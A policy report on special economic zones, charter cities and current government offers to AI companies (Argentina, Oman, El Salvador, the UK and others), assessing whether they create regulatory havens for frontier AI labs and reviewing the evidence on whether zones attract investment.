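# What Special Economic Zones Tell Us About Regulatory Havens for Frontier AI

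## What are special economic zones and charter cities, and what would make one a haven for AI?

A special economic zone (SEZ) is a bounded area in which businesses face different taxes, customs, permits or other rules from the rest of the country. Modern zones appeared in the 1960s, and governments have mostly used them to attract factories. A charter city goes further, as a new city or district with much of its own law and administration. Some governments now make broadly similar offers to AI companies, and some people fear that the most advanced AI work will move to wherever oversight is weakest. Nobody has documented such a move by a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Any forecast therefore has to draw on comparable cases, and zones and charter cities are the obvious place to start.

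### Special economic zones

Later publications still cite the count of zones in *Special Economic Zones*, a chapter of the 2019 World Investment Report by UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body. UNCTAD counts an area only if it has a clear boundary, a regulatory regime distinct from the rest of the economy, and infrastructure support. The regulatory requirement excludes the most areas, including industrial parks and most science parks (the European Union alone has more than 360), because their tenants generally pay the same taxes and follow the same rules as firms outside. UNCTAD also left out nearly 8,400 "free points", which are single production sites that receive zone benefits but are not located in a zone.

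That left 5,383 zones in 147 economies, including 2,543 (47%) in China, 373 in India and 262 in the United States. An older estimate put the world total at 79 in 1975.

Newer totals are rougher. In UNCTAD's *12th World Free Zones Organization World Congress*, a 2026 video message to a meeting in Panama, the speaker mentioned "over 6,000 zones worldwide" without a breakdown. Another common figure, 7,000, goes back at least to UNCTAD's 2022 announcement *New global alliance of special economic zones to boost development*, which added up the zones represented by several trade associations, including one for science parks. *How Special Economic Zones promote household wealth in Africa* (Abagna, Hornok and Mulyukova, 2025) mistakenly credits the 7,000 to UNCTAD's 2019 report. Around 6,000 is a fair guess for today, but only the 2019 figure is based on a country-by-country inventory.

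Most zones are small, from under a hundred to a few hundred hectares, and most accept any kind of business. In rich countries, nine in ten are logistics hubs, where companies store and re-export goods without paying duty. Few zones anywhere specialise in research or new technology. UNCTAD's *Table 21. The Universe of Special Economic Zones (SEZs), 2018* classes 291 of 5,383 zones as innovation-driven.

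Shenzhen is the most famous special economic zone, but it is a poor guide to the rest. The city, next to Hong Kong, had about 30,000 residents in 1980. China let foreign companies operate there under market rules that did not yet apply in most of the country. Mark Lutter, who campaigns for charter cities and regards Shenzhen as a model, writes in *Local Governments Are Changing the World* that the city drew more than half of all foreign direct investment in China in 1981, and that its metropolitan area held 23 million people by 2018. In a reply to Lutter, Sarah Moser of McGill University called his choice of Shenzhen "cherry picking of the highest order". She pointed out that China had closed its economy in 1949 and that foreign companies were eager to reach the world's largest market. If she is right, investors came to Shenzhen partly for access to China's market, which a small country could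 not offer by copying the zone.

### Charter cities

The economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities in a 2009 talk and published the argument the next year in *Technologies, Rules, and Progress* (Romer, 2010). Poor countries copy technologies easily, he argued, but struggle to copy rules, because a national reform forces leaders to persuade or coerce everyone at once. Romer's solution was to let people choose. A government would set aside a nearly empty piece of land, big enough for about 10 million people at Hong Kong's density, write new rules for it, and admit anyone who wanted to live under them.

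Romer saw two ways to run a charter city. A city manager with wide powers could answer to the country's elected leaders, much as Shenzhen's administrators answered to Beijing. Or the host could share control with a foreign government, as in British Hong Kong, but by consent. Investors in roads and power stations need promises that hold for decades, and a foreign partner could help where the host government cannot make such promises credibly. In *Charter Cities Basics*, Fuller describes three roles. A host country supplies the land, a source country supplies the people, and a guarantor ensures that everyone respects the charter. China filled all three roles in Shenzhen.

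So the same city serves as the standard example of a zone and as a forerunner of the charter city. The two ideas differ in degree, by how much law the area makes for itself. At the far end of that scale, *Introduction to Charter Cities* (Mason and Lutter, 2020) describes an ideal in which the host country hands over all authority except criminal law, international treaties and the constitution. Mason and Lutter both work for the Charter Cities Institute, a non-profit that promotes such projects. They reject Romer's foreign guarantor as undesirable and politically unworkable. In their version, a private developer builds the city in partnership with the host, which keeps sovereignty. They expect the first charter cities to get less authority than the ideal. Honduras wrote a version of the charter city into law in 2013.

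They do not discuss what their list of exceptions implies for AI, but under their model a city could write its own rules on testing, licensing and liability for AI models, since these rules need not be criminal law. Any AI treaty its host country had signed would still bind the city.

### Which offers make a regulatory haven

A regulatory haven is a jurisdiction that attracts activity by imposing lighter rules on it than other jurisdictions do. Whether a zone is a haven depends on what it offers. Zones can offer three different things: lower taxes and duties, faster permits and better infrastructure, and exemption from substantive rules, which govern what a company may do and how safely it must do it.

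Lower taxes and duties are by far the most common benefits that zones offer. UNCTAD examined 127 zone laws from 115 countries and found tax breaks in 98 of them, often a holiday of five to ten years, and special customs treatment in 94. Measures to ease investment are the next most common. They appear in 41 laws and include deadlines for official approvals and a single office for all the paperwork. Another 21 laws provide for infrastructure such as electricity and water. Zones for technology companies follow the same pattern. Turkey's technology development zones, for example, exempt profits on software from corporate tax and researchers' pay from income tax, but they do not change the rules on the software itself.

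That tally has no category for exemption from substantive rules. General labour and environmental law normally applies inside zones. The exceptions are mostly about employment. Some zone laws let employers arrange working hours more freely, and Nigeria's lifts restrictions on hiring foreign staff. Other zone laws add duties, such as training local workers or treating waste.

Only this last kind of offer creates a regulatory haven. A company that pays no tax in a zone saves money, but it hasn't escaped regulation if it still has to run the same safety tests as at home. Nor has a company that gets its building permit in one month instead of twelve, if the inspector applies the same standard.

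That proviso matters because a faster process can become a more lenient one. Zone authorities often issue construction permits and environmental assessments while also helping the companies that need them. UNCTAD reports that even where zones had no formal exemption from health and safety rules, officials often enforced those rules weakly to avoid disrupting business. A zone can therefore work as a haven even if its statute doesn't mention it, and anyone who judges AI zones by their published laws alone could miss this.

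A charter city has the power to become a haven but doesn't have to become one. Romer's own example of a useful new rule was a charge for driving at busy times, which most cities lack and many voters resist. Dubai's financial centre, which Lutter treats as a relative of the charter city, hired a British judge to oversee the introduction of common law because local law was poorly suited to modern banking. In both cases the attraction is that the rules differ from those outside, and it would be odd to call them lighter.

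An AI haven is a regulatory haven aimed at the development or running of AI. It may be a zone or a whole country. A zone would qualify if it exempted companies from a duty they have elsewhere, such as testing a model before release, reporting serious accidents, or paying for harm the model causes. Cheap power and an exemption from corporate tax would not by themselves make a data-centre park an AI haven.

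### The parts of a frontier lab

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples of frontier labs. A lab can operate in several places, so a haven might attract one part of it and none of the others. Much of a lab's cost is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. It is useful to separate the compute that trains new models from the compute that serves users, because labs have different reasons for choosing where to put each.

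| Part of the lab | What it consists of | What a move would take |
|---|---|---|
| Legal domicile | The company's registration and the law that governs it | Legal work and possibly a tax bill; staff and machines can stay put |
| Research staff | The people who design and train the models | Persuading scarce, well-paid people to emigrate, and getting them visas |
| Training compute | Data centres that produce new models | Chips, a large site and a great deal of power; users need not be near |
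| Serving compute | Data centres that answer users' requests | Much the same equipment, often spread out for fast responses and to satisfy customers who want their data kept nearby |
| Customers | The people, firms and governments that pay | The lab cannot move them; it can only stop selling in a country |

Different rules also apply to different parts of a lab. A law on how companies train models applies where the training compute is or where the company is, depending on how legislators write it. A law on what companies may sell applies where the customers are, so a lab can't escape it by registering elsewhere. To judge whether frontier labs would move to a haven, one therefore has to ask which part would move and which rules it would escape by moving.

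Companies have long used factory zones to split their operations between countries. When American manufacturers built assembly plants in Mexico's border zone in the 1960s, they moved one stage of production across the border but kept selling in the United States. Zones in small island states go further, where UNCTAD found that most programmes issue a licence or certificate that a company can hold without occupying a shared site. For an AI lab, the equivalent would be changing its domicile while moving little else.

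### Forecasting from comparable cases

The method is to pick a class of past events that resemble the new one, find out how often the outcome occurred, and adjust for how the new case differs. The class should fit the question. Zones are the natural comparison for judging whether special treatment draws investment. Industries that have faced strict rules in one country and lax ones in another are better for judging whether companies leave to escape a rule, and earlier regimes that depended on one government's promise are best for judging whether a special regime lasts.

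Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used this method on charter cities. Too few exist to study directly, so it studied SEZs as the closest analogue. Most zones had grown at roughly the national rate, and no zone policy was clearly associated with faster growth. Since charter cities are even more complicated than SEZs, the researchers saw little reason for confidence. The EA Forum's *Charter cities* reports that Lutter called their conclusions too pessimistic.

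The value of this evidence depends largely on whether special economic zones are the right comparison. The Charter Cities Institute (2021) holds that charter cities differ from zones because they can reform all areas of administration and regulation. On that view, the record of zones with weaker powers is a poor guide to how charter cities would perform. Similarly, if nearly all zones offered tax relief and quick permits, their results are weak evidence about an AI haven that offers freedom from safety rules.

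A class can also mislead because of how its members were chosen. The World Bank's *Special Economic Zones* (2017) points out that most research had looked at the most successful zones, which makes it risky to copy what they did. Its own team studied 346 zones in 22 countries and tracked them by satellite readings of light at night, because reliable statistics were lacking. This was a large improvement, but the sample still excludes zones that never took off. A forecast for AI havens needs to include those failures, since an announced zone that stays empty is one of the outcomes to predict.

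The zone model needs adjusting for AI, because AI products travel over a network. Customs relief, the oldest part of the zone package, does nothing for such products, though it does make imported chips and servers cheaper. Factory zones have also often attracted firms with cheap labour, whereas an AI lab competes for a small number of expensive workers.

UNCTAD expects companies with few physical assets abroad to care less about what zones provide. A frontier lab only partly fits this description. Its research depends on people and know-how, but its data centres, like factories, need land, power and permits on a large scale. Evidence from zones should therefore apply better to data centres than to research staff.

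Lax safety or pollution rules in a factory zone mostly harm its workers and neighbours. But people anywhere can use a model trained in a zone with lax rules, so foreign governments have more reason to respond to an AI haven than to a badly run industrial park.

Finally, there are very few frontier labs. Averages over hundreds of zones and thousands of tenants describe ordinary investors reasonably well, but they are only a rough guide to what a handful of companies will do, and one board's decision could fill a haven or leave it empty.

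## What special rules are governments offering AI companies?

Politicians use "AI zone" and "AI haven" for very different schemes, most of which cut taxes or speed up building. Even an offer to lift rules creates a haven only if there is a rule to escape, and few places regulate the training of frontier models. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. Argentina, Oman and El Salvador, which make three of the boldest offers, have no comparable rules.

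### Argentina's promise not to regulate

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has made the clearest offer of a haven. "We are not going to regulate artificial intelligence," he told the US Chamber of Commerce in Washington in October 2026. According to ABC News' *Argentina's Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026), an Associated Press report, Milei believes this gives Argentina an advantage while the European Union and a growing number of American states adopt new rules.

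His other argument is Patagonia's geography. The region has empty plains where a noisy data centre would disturb few people, cold air to cool the machines, strong wind, and one of the world's largest shale deposits to fuel power stations. Data centres have become unpopular in the United States and Europe, partly because they compete with residents for electricity, and officials in Patagonia hope to attract projects that other places refuse. Several American technology companies have sent people to meet Milei and his aides.

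Milei's promise has little legal effect. He stated his intent for the future, but a speech does not bind Argentina's Congress or its next president. It also does not lift any existing duty, because Argentina had no rules on frontier models. A lab that moved there would find no local AI law, as in most other countries.

Critics object that he wants Argentina to use AI without safeguards. Others doubt that Argentines would gain much from the data centres, which employ relatively few people. Alan Rocha Varsanyi of Observatorio Petrolero Sur, an Argentine environmental group, expects companies such as OpenAI to export the computing capacity wherever they need it.

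### Companies run by AI

Milei's government has also proposed what he calls "non-human corporations" in a bill to replace the 1972 company law. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), the bill's original text would have let companies use AI systems to carry out functions and make management decisions. It would also have recognised decentralised autonomous organisations, which run wholly or partly on software and keep their records on a blockchain.

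Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, took the bill to the Senate in June 2026. Ybarra (2026) reported in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* that he saw no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe than ordinary ones. His government presents the bill as an update of company law for firms built on AI and blockchain.

The main objection is liability. If software makes a decision that injures someone, the victim needs a person or company to sue. Daniel Bensusán, an opposition senator and vice-chair of the committee examining the bill, warned that nobody would be held responsible for the harm, according to La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026). After the June hearing, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) listed other critics' concerns about money laundering, weaker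 state supervision and lost jobs.

In August the government backed down when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that every automated company would need a responsible person. El Día concluded that this ruled out a company with no human involvement.

But the concession may be weaker than it sounds, because the responsible party can be a "natural or legal person", and a legal person can be another company. Bullrich spoke at one point of physical people being responsible, but she also said the governing body would need at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. On that wording, a second company could fill the post. Humans would then be involved only indirectly, as directors or owners of the company responsible for the AI. Victims could sue that company, but it might not be able to pay them if it had few assets.

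A month later, experts interviewed by the Spanish news agency EFE criticized the bill as an unprecedented leap into the void. They said Argentina would become a "laboratory of artificial impunity", a phrase ABC Color used in its headline, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026).

The bill is not yet law, and in August it was still in a Senate committee. Congress is holding an extraordinary session in December 2026, but it may deal only with subjects that the president puts on the agenda. The company bill is not on the list in Política Argentina's *La mesa política definió el cronograma de sesiones extraordinarias para diciembre* (2026). Milei then added two bills, one on carbon markets and one on mid-sized investments (Slucki, *Milei envió dos nuevos proyectos a extraordinarias con bajas impositivas*, 2026). Unless he adds the company bill too, it will have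 to wait until 2027.

Even if the bill passes, a frontier lab would gain little from it, because it would change company law without affecting how labs train or test models. OpenAI and its rivals have human directors and show no sign of wanting to do without them. The bill would matter more to people who want to set up businesses for AI agents to run.

### Argentina's tax cut

The third Argentine measure, a bill known as Súper RIGI, is the most valuable to a company that builds data centres. It would extend an existing incentive scheme for large investments to AI and other emerging industries. For projects of at least $1 billion in those industries, it would cut the corporate income tax rate from 25% to 15%. A data centre with $100 million of taxable profit a year would pay $15 million instead of $25 million.

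El Litoral's *El Senado busca el dictamen del super-Rigi* (2026) sets out further benefits:

- Companies could deduct 60% of their investment from taxable profit in the first year and 20% in each of the next two. A $1 billion project could thus write off $600 million almost at once.
- They could carry losses forward without a time limit.
- The tax on dividends would start at 7% and later fall to 3.5%.
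- The state would guarantee stable terms for about 30 years.

Almost all of this is the first kind of offer, lower taxes and duties. The bill also offers exceptional treatment on currency controls and regulation, but none of its known terms exempts AI developers from a safety duty.

The Senate has not yet voted on the bill. The lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, passed it in June by 130 votes to 106 with 7 abstentions, according to Los Andes' *El Súper RIGI ya tiene media sanción*. It then stalled in the Senate, where Milei depends on allied parties. By early September, according to M24Digital's *Super-RIGI* (2026), his senators had accepted two of the allies' demands: large data centres would have to build their own electrical substations, and investors would have to buy a minimum share from local suppliers. Casal's *Súper RIGI estancado en el Senado* (2026) still reported a deadlock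 in mid-October.

*Diputados sesionará dos veces a mediados de diciembre* (Balza, 2026) reported on 4 December that the Senate was due to consider an amended version of the bill. The Deputies would then have to approve it again, and they have tentatively scheduled it for 17 December. The government evidently expects the Senate to act before then.

La Prensa's *Media sanción de la Cámara Alta al nuevo régimen de incentivos fiscales* (2026) reports that in late October the Senate voted 60 to 2 for a smaller, separate bill, an incentive scheme called RIIR that starts at $12 million and is aimed largely at suppliers to big mining projects. That vote did not cut the tax on billion-dollar AI projects.

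Opponents of Súper RIGI complain mostly about what Argentina would get in return. The Associated Press noted that companies would not have to reserve computing capacity for local use or disclose their energy and water consumption. Environmentalists also object to giving data centres priority access to strategic resources, according to iProfesional's *Regimen para data centers en Argentina genero polémica y preocupa a ambientalistas* (2026). Jorge Capitanich, a Peronist senator, criticised the growing number of incentive schemes as "patches" and asked for similar help for firms already operating in the country.

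### Oman's AI zone

Oman offers an actual zone, which Sultan Haitham bin Tarik created in 2026 by Royal Decree 50/2026. The site is in Al Seeb, part of greater Muscat, and covers about 104,000 square metres, which is small even for a special economic zone. It has room for offices, laboratories and perhaps a modest data centre, but hardly for the kind of site where frontier labs train their largest models.

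Oman's AI zone falls under the country's general framework for special economic zones, which usually offers tax and customs relief and full foreign ownership. *Oman's artificial intelligence (AI) zone in a nutshell* (2026), a column in the Oman Observer, promises "incentives, exemptions and a more flexible regulatory setup", along with faster licences and easier access to investors. It doesn't identify any AI rule that tenants would be exempt from, and "flexible" could mean anything from a helpful licensing office to a waiver of safety duties. With no known waiver, the zone is best classed as an offer of lower taxes and faster permits.

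Its promoters describe it as a "controlled environment" in which start-ups, foreign technology companies and researchers can build and test products, and they don't present it as an escape from regulation either. Oman wants its digital economy to grow from about 2% of national output in 2021 to 10% by 2040. The columnist expects foreign companies to value a less crowded way into the region. Neighbouring countries have invested in AI for longer and on a larger scale, so Oman may need more than tax relief to stand out.

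### El Salvador's liability shield

El Salvador has gone further than Argentina or Oman in one respect, by protecting AI developers from liability when other people misuse their models. Its legislature included this protection in a February 2025 law to promote AI, and created a national agency to carry out the law. If a criminal used a company's model to commit fraud, for example, a victim might ordinarily argue that the company had been careless in releasing the model without safeguards. The law is meant to protect the company from that claim.

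This falls under the third kind of offer, exemption from substantive rules, and it fits the definition of an AI haven better than anything Argentina or Oman has enacted. Companies in El Salvador can combine it with a 2023 law that exempts technology businesses, including AI developers, from income tax for 15 years.

Supporters want to attract developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter. Once a model is public, its developer can't control what others do with it, and the threat of lawsuits could discourage small teams from publishing. Supporters argue that toolmakers should not be liable for crimes other people commit with their tools.

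The counter-argument is that developers affect how easy misuse is when they decide how much to test a model, which safeguards to build in, and whether to release it for download. Liability gives them a financial reason to choose carefully, and a shield removes part of it. But El Salvador can shield developers only from claims that its own law governs, and most of a frontier lab's users, and therefore most potential victims, live elsewhere.

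### Zones that speed up building

Richer countries have mostly offered to help AI companies build faster. In January 2025 Britain announced AI Growth Zones, sites where data-centre developers get help with planning permission and connections to the electricity grid. The government did so when it accepted a plan by Matt Clifford, a technology investor who advised the prime minister. The first zone was at Culham in Oxfordshire, the home of Britain's nuclear fusion programme, and ministers later added others, including one in north-east England. Ministers sought sites that could supply at least 500 megawatts by 2030.

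The British government argues that the country has plenty of AI researchers but too little computing hardware, and it blames slow planning and queues for grid connections. Residents and environmental groups worry about water and electricity use. A growth zone changes where and how fast a company may build, but any rules on AI models apply equally inside and outside the zone.

OpenAI has asked the United States for something similar. In policy papers from late 2024 and early 2025, it proposed "AI economic zones", in which local, state and federal governments would work with industry to speed up permits for data centres and for the solar farms, wind farms and reactors that power them. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI also asked for relief from state AI laws for companies that voluntarily cooperate with the federal government. That request is much closer to an exemption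 from safety rules than the zones are, but it would apply across the country.

The most detailed American plan comes from Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, he proposes regions where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

The first is electricity. More than 70% of the energy projects waiting to join the American grid withdraw because of the delay. A new transmission line takes ten years on average, and the country now builds about 500 miles a year, down from 4,000 in 2013. Fist would have the president appoint an "AI infrastructure czar" to choose the zones, many of them on federal land or at old coal plants that already have grid connections. The government would then use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the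 president direct industry for national security, to prioritize orders for turbines and transformers. It would also lend money for new kinds of power station.

The second problem is theft and sabotage. A lab that spent enough to keep out the best state-backed hackers would fall behind rivals that spent less, so none of them spends enough. Fist proposes giving companies faster permits and cheaper finance only if they commit to much stronger security. The government would set security standards, test the defences, screen staff with access to sensitive equipment, and track hardware shipments. Every company in the zones would bear the same cost, so security would no longer put any of them at a disadvantage.

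A special compute zone can be stricter than its surroundings on one subject and laxer on another. Companies inside would have AI security duties that companies outside do not. But Fist would also waive some environmental reviews and use a national-security exemption from the Endangered Species Act, so wildlife could lose protection that it has elsewhere.

The federal government has adopted only part of the idea of exchanging public help for stronger security. President Biden's order on AI infrastructure, issued in January 2025, opened federal land to data centres and set some security requirements, which Fist considers too weak. He also criticises its clean energy requirements, because he expects gas turbines to supply much of the power in the near term. President Trump replaced that order in July 2025 with one that speeds up permits for large data centres but does not require stronger security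 in return.

European advocates of special compute zones also want to build data centres faster at chosen sites. The AI Act would still apply in any such zone inside the European Union.

### Freedom Cities

In a March 2023 campaign video, Donald Trump proposed a contest to choose up to ten new "Freedom Cities", which developers would build on empty federal land. The video focused on homes, industry and flying cars rather than AI. After Trump returned to office, a lobbying group called the Freedom Cities Coalition promoted a version much closer to a charter city. People connected with Próspera, the Honduran charter city, took part in the coalition's campaign.

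The coalition wanted cities where companies could test new medicines and construct reactors and buildings without the usual federal approvals. It suggested several legal routes, including special jurisdictions on federal land and agreements between states. Supporters argue that agencies weigh the harm from a bad product more heavily than the harm from delaying a good one, and that a few cities could try other rules without forcing them on the whole country. Opponents answer that drug trials and reactors endanger people who never agreed to the experiment, and they fear that investors would have more say than voters in these cities.

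So far, Congress has passed no law to create a Freedom City, and none exists. The proposal's supporters want relief from federal approvals, but no federal agency has to approve a new frontier AI model before release. A Freedom City could relieve a lab of safety duties only if its charter also overrode state laws such as California's, or if Congress first passed a federal rule to exempt the lab from.

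### A zone without copyright

Another idea, suggested for the Gulf, is a zone where copyright would not restrict AI training. This would appeal to labs because they train on enormous quantities of text and images, and owners of that material have sued many of them. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books.

Such a zone would be a regulatory haven because it would exempt companies from a substantive rule, but copyright protects the income of authors and publishers, not the safety of models. Labs can also find lenient copyright rules outside the Gulf. Japan and Singapore already allow companies to copy protected works for data analysis, including AI training, under certain conditions. Authors in all these places object that companies profit from their work without paying for it.

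Saudi Arabia has published a more developed proposal with a different aim. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, issued for comment in April 2025, would let foreign governments and companies run data centres in the kingdom under foreign law, so a customer could store data there and keep the legal protection of its own country. The foreign rules could well be stricter than the Saudi ones.

### Regulatory sandboxes

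A regulatory sandbox relaxes some rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product under supervision. Britain's financial regulator made the idea popular in 2016, and governments have since copied it for AI.

The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up AI sandboxes. A company agrees a testing plan with the authorities, and if it follows the plan and their guidance in good faith, the authorities will not fine it for breaking the Act during the test. The company still has to compensate anyone it harms, and the authorities can stop the test if they find serious risks the company cannot reduce. Utah and Texas also have AI sandboxes. Britain proposed one called the AI Growth Lab in October 2025, and said the lab would not relax safety rules, workers' protections or fundamental rights.

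A more permissive version is the SANDBOX Act, a bill that US Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025. Companies could ask for a two-year waiver of federal rules that hinder an AI product, and could renew it for up to a total of ten years. Cruz argues that rules written before modern AI needlessly block useful products, and that applicants would have to explain how they would manage the risks. Consumer groups reply that ten years is too long to count as a test, and that the public would bear the risk if a product failed.

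Sandboxes help companies with medical or financial products more than companies training frontier models. A hospital tool may need a waiver from a medical rule before anyone can try it on patients, but a lab doesn't need federal permission to train a larger model in the United States.

### How few offers lift a safety rule

El Salvador's law is the only measure in force that gives developers lasting relief from responsibility for harm from their models, and it covers only misuse by others. The other offers cut costs, speed up construction, relax rules on other subjects, or have not yet become law.

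| Offer | Main kind of offer | Status in December 2026 | Does it exempt frontier development from a safety rule that would otherwise apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milei's promise not to regulate AI | Freedom from future rules | Political promise | No; Argentina has no such rule to lift |
| Argentina's company-law bill | Change to company law | Before the Senate; not on the December agenda | No; it concerns companies run by AI |
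| Argentina's Súper RIGI | Lower taxes | Passed by the Deputies; Senate vote pending | No |
| Oman's AI zone | Lower taxes, faster permits | Created by decree | None known |
| El Salvador's AI law | Exemption from liability | Passed in 2025 | Partly; it covers misuse by other people |
| UK AI Growth Zones | Faster building | Under way | No |
| OpenAI's AI economic zones | Faster building | Proposal | No |
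| American special compute zones | Faster building, finance | Proposal | No; they would add security duties |
| European special compute zones | Faster building | Proposal | No |
| Freedom Cities | Exemption from federal approvals | Proposal; no law passed | Only if a charter displaced state AI laws |
| Gulf zone without copyright | Exemption from copyright | Idea | No; copyright is not a safety rule |
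| Saudi Global AI Hub Law | Choice of foreign law | Draft published in 2025 | No; foreign rules would apply instead |
| EU AI sandboxes | Temporary, supervised relief | Required by the AI Act | Only from fines, and only during a test |
| SANDBOX Act | Waivers of federal rules | Bill introduced in 2025 | Hardly; no federal licence is needed to train a model |

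## Do special economic zones attract investment?

Most offers to AI companies consist of lower taxes and faster building, and special economic zones have offered factories much the same for decades. Economists have tried to estimate how much investment the zones attracted that would not have come anyway. They have found large effects in China and mixed ones elsewhere, and tax breaks seem to explain little of the difference between successful zones and the rest.

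### The selection problem

Governments like to judge zones by the number of businesses and jobs in them. India had set up more than 350 zones by 2020, with over 5,600 businesses and 2.5 million jobs, according to the Kiel Centre for Globalization (KCG) in Germany. KCG points out that such totals are not enough to establish what the zones achieved. Some of those businesses would have opened in India without a zone, perhaps in the same town.

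Governments also often choose sites where growth was likely anyway. This selection problem makes zones look more effective than they are. In *Do Place-Based Policies Work* (2019), a summary of her research, Jin Wang explains that China's first zones went to coastal cities that already had better roads, ports, airports and telephone networks than the cities that got zones later. Burge and Wu (2017) faced the same problem when they studied how Chinese provinces try to attract foreign companies. The provinces that promoted themselves most had the most foreign investment, but there was only limited evidence that the promotion had caused it.

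The error can also be to underestimate a zone's effect. Some governments put zones in poor regions hoping to revive them, and a zone there may look like a failure even if it helped.

Researchers usually estimate a zone's effect by comparing changes in investment in similar places with and without one. Suppose annual investment rises from $100 million to $180 million after a city gets a zone, and from $100 million to $150 million in a similar city without one. The second city suggests that $50 million of the first city's $80 million increase would have happened anyway, so the zone's estimated effect is $30 million a year. This method assumes that investment would have grown by the same amount in both cities without the zone. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether investment grew similarly in the two cities in the years before the zone.

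### Measuring zones from space

Where zone statistics are missing, researchers use satellite readings of light at night (nightlights data) as a stand-in for economic activity. An American military weather programme supplies readings for 1992 to 2012, on a brightness scale from 0 to 63, for squares about one kilometre wide.

In *Toward economically dynamic special economic zones in emerging countries*, Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong (2019) drew a circle around each zone and added up the light inside it. They checked the method on zones for which they had other figures and found that brighter zones had more companies and workers.

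The measure has known faults. Highways and crowded neighbourhoods add light that has nothing to do with the zone, so the researchers adjusted for both. A factory that switches from shirts to microchips may also earn far more without getting any brighter. Nightlights can replace missing statistics, but they don't solve the selection problem, because a zone in a promising place will still be brighter than one in a bad place.

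### The largest comparison of zones

Frick and colleagues used the World Bank's sample of 346 zones in 22 countries. The World Bank started with a database of 553 zones and kept only those that were open by 2007 and covered 50 to 1,000 hectares, because satellites measure very small and very large zones poorly. The Dominican Republic, for example, had more than 60 zones, but only 10 were large enough to include. Of the 346 zones, 165 were in Vietnam or South Korea. The results therefore describe established, medium-sized zones, many of them in East Asia.

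Between 2007 and 2012, light from the average zone grew by 14.7%. The median was only 2.8%, so a minority of fast growers pulled up the average. Light grew by more than 5% in 163 zones, fell by more than 5% in 33, and changed little in the other 150.

On average, the zones grew about as fast as their countries, with a ratio of zone growth to national growth of 0.98. Only 65 zones clearly outpaced their country, and about a quarter fell well behind. The average ratio was no higher than 1.06 in any country.

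These figures are good evidence that most established zones don't keep growing faster than the national economy, but they can miss a great deal of investment that a zone attracted at the start. A zone that filled up with factories in 1998 and then grew at the national pace counts as ordinary here.

The researchers then looked for what the faster-growing zones had in common. Older zones grew more slowly. Each extra year in operation was associated with about 0.4 percentage points less growth over the five-year period, even after the researchers allowed for how bright the zone already was. Growth was faster in larger zones, in zones near the country's largest city, and in countries with an industrial base and easy access to the big markets of North America and Europe. Within a country, zones in poorer regions grew faster, probably because wages there were lower.

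Attempts to move into more advanced products had disappointing results. Zones with a high-tech focus tended to grow more slowly than zones for basic manufacturing, but the difference lost statistical significance when the researchers left out Vietnam, South Korea or China. Nightlights are also worst at detecting progress toward more advanced products.

The policies that zone promoters recommend made surprisingly little difference. Frick and colleagues found no clear link between zone growth and private management, an independent regulator or a single office for paperwork. Tax breaks had no clear link with growth across the whole sample. When the researchers let the effect vary with national income, zones with more generous corporate tax exemptions grew faster in countries where output per person exceeded about $5,100, and more slowly in poorer countries. Zones that required tenants to be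 foreign-owned also grew more slowly, which suggests that this requirement was harmful.

These are all correlations, and the selection problem applies to policies as well as places. A government that struggles to attract companies may offer bigger tax breaks to compensate, which would make the tax breaks look useless even if they helped. Nearly every zone also offers some tax relief, so there are few zones without it for comparison.

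### Growth around the zones

A zone might still be worth having if it helps the surrounding area grow. Frick and Rodríguez-Pose (2019), in *Are special economic zones in emerging countries a catalyst for the growth*, tested this on the same 346 zones. Where a zone's light grew by 10 percentage points more, light grew by about 3.8 points more within 10 kilometres, 3.4 within 20 and 2.2 within 50. The link at 50 kilometres disappeared when they controlled for differences between regions.

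Areas far from any city of at least 300,000 people grew more slowly, probably because a remote zone has few local suppliers to buy from and few skilled workers to train.

These estimates may be too high. A new port or highway could help a zone and its neighbours at the same time, with neither causing the other's growth. The measurement of a zone's light also includes some light from nearby streets, which would make the zone and its neighbours appear to move together. Even if the estimates are right, the benefits are local, so a zone can help a town or a small region but is unlikely to transform a country.

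### Why companies choose a zone

*What Draws Investment to Special Economic Zones* (Frick and Rodríguez-Pose, 2023) examines why companies chose their zones, which satellite data can't show. It draws on interviews in 2018 with senior managers of 103 companies in seven zones. The zones were in Colombia, Ethiopia, Malaysia, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa and Vietnam. The interviewers asked foreign companies why they had picked the country, and all companies why they had picked the zone. Managers answered in their own words, and the interviewers then grouped the answers.

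| Reason for choosing the country | Foreign companies | Reason for choosing the zone | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to markets | 75% | Infrastructure in the zone | 52% |
| Political stability and business climate | 42% | Good location, such as near a port | 37% |
| Government support | 41% | Services in the zone | 37% |
| Low labour costs | 39% | Tax incentives | 27% |
| Skilled workers | 19% | Cheap land or buildings | 21% |
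| Customers or suppliers nearby | 18% | Customers or suppliers nearby | 19% |

Only 13% mentioned tax incentives as a reason to invest in the country. "We can have fiscal incentives in any country," one manager explained. Companies expected tax relief everywhere, so it rarely persuaded them to invest, though its absence might have deterred them. Incentives mattered more once a company had a shortlist. Companies also often mentioned the right to import materials and machinery duty-free, because most foreign companies bought some of their inputs abroad.

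Overall, almost a third of the companies said they would not have invested in the country without its zone policy. In Ethiopia the share was almost 80%, while in Vietnam 84% said they would have invested anyway. Ethiopia's roads, power supply and waste treatment were so poor outside the industrial parks that investors saw no alternative. The parks also had ready-built factories, which let companies try out the country without risking much money. Vietnam already had cheap, fairly skilled workers and access to several markets.

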